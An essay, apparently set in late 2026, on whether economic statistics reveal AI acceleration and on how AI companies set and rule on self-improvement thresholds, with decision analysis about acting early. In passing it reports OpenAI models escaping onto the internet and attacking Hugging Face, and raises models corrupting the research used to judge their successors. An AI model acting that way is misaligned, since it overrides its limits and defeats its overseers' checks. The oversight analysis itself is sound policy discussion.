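Published figures put US economic growth at annual rates of 2.1, 2.2 and 4.3 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026. The average, about 2.9 per cent, is unremarkable. The third quarter was strong, and RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) attributes the upward revision to that quarter's figure mainly to investment and consumer spending.

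AI contributed to that growth, though not necessarily by making anyone more productive. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics credited a "rampant AI boom" and expected growth to depend increasingly on capital spending. Building a data centre adds to measured output even if nobody ever uses it.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022. They spent roughly $380 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that they will spend $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. If all of the 2026 increase were spent in the United States, it would exceed 1 per cent of national output, although imported chips would reduce its effect on growth. The spending shows that these companies expect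 AI to be extremely valuable. Storm (2026) argues in *Russell's Teapot* that they are wrong and that AI is a bubble near its peak, because the new tools will do little for productivity.

Productivity figures have not settled that argument. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is less than Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025, so productivity growth has not accelerated. The Tribune gives an average of 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. If productivity growth varies by 1.5 points a year, as in the example above, the difference between those averages is only about 1.2 standard errors, and nearly half of the later period came before ChatGPT. Hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent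 more than prices over the past year, which suggests neither a wage boom nor a collapse.

Businesses are adopting AI steadily. A quarter of US firms use it, and more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Measures of adoption by workers are less consistent. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* cites one survey in which the share of workers using generative AI at work had fallen and two in which it was still rising towards half.

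McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. One would expect this early in a J-curve, or if AI were less useful than its buyers had hoped. Competition could also keep the figure low, since a company that cuts its costs and passes the saving on to customers earns no extra profit.

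AI companies' revenue is the only economic series that looks explosive. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because companies pay only for what they find useful, which makes it hard to manipulate. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd did not expect this to last, because Anthropic could not obtain enough computing power. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much customers benefit. They may be experimenting with AI, or switching to it from other software, in which case some of the AI companies' new revenue is revenue that other software companies have lost.

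### Whether AI could be far ahead of the figures

An intelligence explosion could begin inside AI companies without visibly affecting national output. Suppose that 20,000 AI researchers each do work worth $500,000 a year, and that AI makes them ten times as productive. Even if statisticians recorded the full value, the extra $90 billion would be about 0.3 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, or one-fifth of the ordinary yearly variation in the example above. Yet such a change could greatly speed up AI development.

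AI could also transform some industries long before others. Farboodi and colleagues describe a densely connected "core" of industries that produce a lot of useful data. AI trained on this data takes over more of the core's work, which produces more data, while the rest of the economy still relies on people. Automation can be rapid at first, but the last tasks take a very long time. If companies can keep adding capital, output in the model still explodes at a finite date. Slow adoption outside the core is therefore compatible with an eventual singularity, though it doesn't make one more likely.

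Flat statistics are strong evidence that AI had not already transformed the whole economy by late 2026, because growth of even 6 per cent would probably have shown in them within a year or two. They are only weak evidence about whether AI research has become self-sustaining.

The gap between AI and the rest of the economy can't widen indefinitely if companies sell what they build. Suppose AI companies' revenue is $100 billion a year and grows fivefold annually. After two years it would be $2.5 trillion, or 8 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, and after three years $12.5 trillion, or 42 per cent. Well before then, either revenue growth would slow sharply or the national accounts would look very different. A company that kept its best models for its own research could avoid this limit for longer, but it would still have to pay for chips.

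## Setting a threshold and ruling on whether it has been crossed

Economic statistics would probably reveal an intelligence explosion too late, so preparing in time requires evidence from inside the AI companies. Several companies have written down in advance what evidence would make them change course. Two applied their rules in November 2026. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and a week later OpenAI released a model that it rated "High" for self-improvement.

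### Why commit in advance

A company that writes down its standard of proof a year before the evidence arrives doesn't yet know which answer it will want. If it waits for the evidence, it will choose the standard when it has a finished model to sell and rivals close behind, and so has a reason to prefer one answer.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such rules if-then commitments, meaning that a company will take certain precautions if AI gains a certain ability. He compares them to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and keeps improving. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so he prefers vague commitments now to rigorous ones later, and he expects companies to revise them often.

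But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or escaping a promise. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without publishing the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The revision came seven months before the model's release, so the promise was hardly dropped at the last minute, but Anthropic's main version history did not mention its removal.

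Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, it would stop training if AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses, which a board member contrasted with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it was just as true in 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that people had made important decisions based on the old promises.

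Anthropic's duty to delay now applies only if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

### What the companies watch for

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives two ways to cross that threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

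Anthropic defines doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. The company compares the new pace with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Using both reduces the risk that the baseline is an unusually slow period.

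An earlier version of the threshold was to compress two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Anthropic explained that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April it chose the pace. It said the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings give very different results. With the labour exponent of 0.4 used earlier, doubling researchers' productivity makes research only 1.3 times as fast. The code figures for the first quarter of 2026 implied a productivity uplift of 2.4, so if the threshold had been for productivity, Anthropic would already have crossed it when it published the new wording.

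Anthropic has also raised its threshold for how much human work a model must be able to replace. In March 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company planned to add security protections once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. The current policy refers to the entire research staff.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is Critical if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it produces a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and the company sustains that pace for several months.

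The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but does not specify how much faster progress must be. A company and its critics could therefore agree that progress was 1.5 times as fast as before and still disagree about whether that was substantial.

| Threshold | What the company measures | Baseline | Consequence |
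|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | Whether AI could replace its research staff, or the pace of AI progress | Its present staff, or twice the pace without much help from AI | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment checks, outside review of heavily redacted reports |
| OpenAI: High | How much a model helps researchers | 2024 | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
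| OpenAI: Critical | Superhuman research ability, or the time taken by a generational improvement | One-fifth of the time in 2024 | Safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases the model |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | The pace of AI progress | Historical rates | Tighter security, and a safety review before launch or large-scale internal use |

The LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement or "several months", and that OpenAI itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. It also argues that the Critical threshold comes too late. A simple calculation supports this. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make the equivalent of 15 months of progress at its 2024 pace before the condition on speed could be met. If it means six, OpenAI would make the equivalent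 of two and a half years of progress.

The post proposes that OpenAI stop when an independent body finds that METR's time horizon has passed two months. This threshold would be clearer but hard to apply, because two months of full-time work is roughly 350 hours, and METR warned in May that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Anthropic's ruling

Anthropic's February risk report put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. In its May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. Besides criticising the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before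 it could automate all of it. The second objection mattered more because it described what Anthropic would be arguing about six months later.

Anthropic's August report, which covered events up to 15 July, rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before because the company's best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the pace had doubled. The public version of the report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2".

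Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Anthropic's statement was therefore literally true, but a reader of the public report could not know whether "less than a factor of 2" meant 1.2 or 1.97. The margin of error in such estimates is also far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

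METR published this criticism in November, together with its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. It thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra was more confident, writing in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that, on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

The philosopher Toby Ord had doubts. Like dprkay on LessWrong, he allowed for a one-off jump at Mythos, which he attributed to a much larger training run. Rodriguez reports that, on Ord's reading, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. If he is right, outsiders have been debating the less important evidence.

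On 10 November, in an amendment to its public share offering documents, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. Rodriguez took this to mean that Anthropic had crossed its line. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch, reported that the company might soon do so and that no current model had. The reports differed because the threshold's wording, "observe or expect", lets a company meet it before any of its models is over the line.

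Ruling on the basis of what a company expects is useful because precautions take time to build. But outsiders cannot check those expectations, and the company decides when they are firm enough to announce. Anthropic's private figure was 1.97 in the summer, so anyone there who thought the pace would keep rising already had grounds to expect a doubling. If the July models had crossed the line, the company took nearly four months to acknowledge it, about as long as the recession-dating committee took to identify the 2020 downturn. At twice the usual pace, AI would make nearly eight months of ordinary progress in that time.

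Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had not always identified a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so in future. Its share sale would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The sale gave Anthropic a reason to disclose risks, because buyers can sue over those a company conceals, but also a reason to emphasise acceleration, because investors are attracted to a company whose products are improving ever faster.

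Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do next. It was also considering a change to its policy to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models. It said it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

### OpenAI's ruling on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's determination that Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement and that Sol did not. OpenAI called Astra the first such model it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model had met the threshold earlier.

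OpenAI based the ruling on tests of ability, not on the pace of its own research. Astra had to find out why real research experiments had failed, write faster programs for OpenAI's chips, train a small language model in less time, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. Such tests can be run before release, whereas a change of pace takes months to establish, but they do not measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become. Astra and Sol have very similar scores on OpenAI's version of the capability index, although they were on opposite sides of the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with what staff have learned from using the model.

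OpenAI used a lower standard of proof for hacking. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, it still rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, High for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, 2026) that if escaping onto the internet and attacking another company did not make a model Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. In August, while still testing its next model, Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical. By November it rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical outright.

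"Cannot rule out" is the most cautious standard in use, and it gave OpenAI about three months to tighten security before the firmer ruling. It would also suit self-improvement, where firm proof takes longest. But a company with poor tests can rule out almost nothing, so the warning could remain in place permanently.

### Panels and forecasting questions

The parties to a contract can leave the ruling to outsiders. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified such a declaration, so OpenAI had a reason to declare early and Microsoft had a reason to resist. The companies' announcement did not define AGI. OpenAI's charter describes it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but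 "most" could refer to the number of jobs or to the wages paid for them. The panel would rule only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it could reject a false one but could not identify AGI that OpenAI had not declared.

The forecasting website Metaculus asks how many months will pass between the first general AI and the first superintelligence. A related question dates general AI from when somebody has devised, tested and publicly announced a system that passes a list of tests, including a long Turing test and the assembly of a model car. Dating general AI from its announcement can understate the gap. Suppose a company uses such a system in secret for six months, announces it, and produces a superintelligence two months later. Forecasters would record a gap of two months, although the company had been using the system for eight.

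Neither method was designed to detect an acceleration in research. An expert panel could do so if it had a company's records and the right to open a case itself. Metaculus has only public information, so its terms are useful for deciding afterwards what happened but much less useful for warning anyone.

### Who can see the evidence

Anthropic's staff see the most. The company promises to give at least 200 employees its complete risk reports and the rest of its regularly cleared staff a minimally redacted version. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But they depend on the company for their income, and by late 2026 many presumably held shares that were about to become easy to sell.

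The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", Sam McCandlish, approve each report and decide whether its assessment of risk is adequate. McCandlish is the cofounder who defended the redactions of METR's assessment. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterwards, but they must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. The trust can also demand an outside review, though it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

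Invited evaluators see much of what staff see but may not be able to publish it. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to protect trade secrets, privacy and public safety, and to comply with the law. McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's assessment on grounds of trade secrets and public safety. Outsiders should be in a better position once a model crosses the threshold. If the report on that model omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to assess the risk, Anthropic must give an independent reviewer an almost complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may disagree in public and judge whether the redactions were justified, but they cannot reveal the redacted information.

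Governments have limited access to developers' evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* describes a state bill, since passed, that would require developers to report security incidents within 15 days and share internal risk assessments in confidence. Officials who receive an assessment see the company's conclusions, but not necessarily the scores and records needed to recalculate them. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to use its power to demand documents and read METR's full assessment.

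The public sees only redacted reports and system cards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed in May to publishing more detail about how AI tools had sped up its work. A numerical estimate of the speedup with a margin of error would have been more useful in August than the phrase "less than a factor of 2", and would have revealed little about the company's methods.

### The cost of being early or late

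How sure somebody should be before acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A false alarm delays useful products, lets rivals catch up and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the delays. After its August ruling, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company has paused some internal training, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and accepted slower releases.

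If a company recognises too late that a threshold has been crossed, stronger models will already be helping to build their successors under safeguards meant for weaker ones. By then, thieves may have copied a model, or a model may have corrupted the research the company uses to judge the next one. Unlike a pause in training, the theft of a model cannot be reversed.

The table uses made-up figures for harm, in arbitrary units. Taking early precautions always does 10 units of harm through lost time. If the acceleration turns out to sustain itself, it does 100 units of harm to an unprepared world, and early precautions prevent half of that.

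| Decision | Acceleration sustains itself | Acceleration fades |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 60 (10 for the delay, 50 for remaining harm) | 10 (false alarm) |
| Wait for firm evidence | 100 (late alarm) | 0 |

If p is the probability that the acceleration sustains itself, acting has an expected loss of 10 + 50p and waiting has one of 100p, so acting is better when p is above 20 per cent. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the loss it causes, divided by the loss it would prevent, is less than p. Keeping complete logs of AI research might cause a loss of 1 and prevent one of 20, which makes it worth doing when p is above 5 per cent. A long pause that causes a loss of 40 and prevents one of 80 would be worth it only above 50 per cent. A single threshold for every precaution is therefore a poor design, and Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible.

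Waiting may still be right if better evidence is about to arrive. METR's investigation with Anthropic's data took 11 weeks, which is a short delay if the takeoff lasts ten years. But on the 24-month hyperbolic path described earlier, someone who began the same investigation in month 21 would finish with about two weeks left.

The calculation also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose a company bears the full loss from a delay but only a fifth of the harm, because the rest falls on other people. Its expected loss is then 10 + 10p if it acts and 20p if it waits, so it would gain nothing by acting even if it were certain that the acceleration would sustain itself. Lawsuits, regulation and the conscience of its staff can raise the company's share of the harm. Without them, the company will tend to rule later than the public would want, even if everyone involved reads the evidence honestly.
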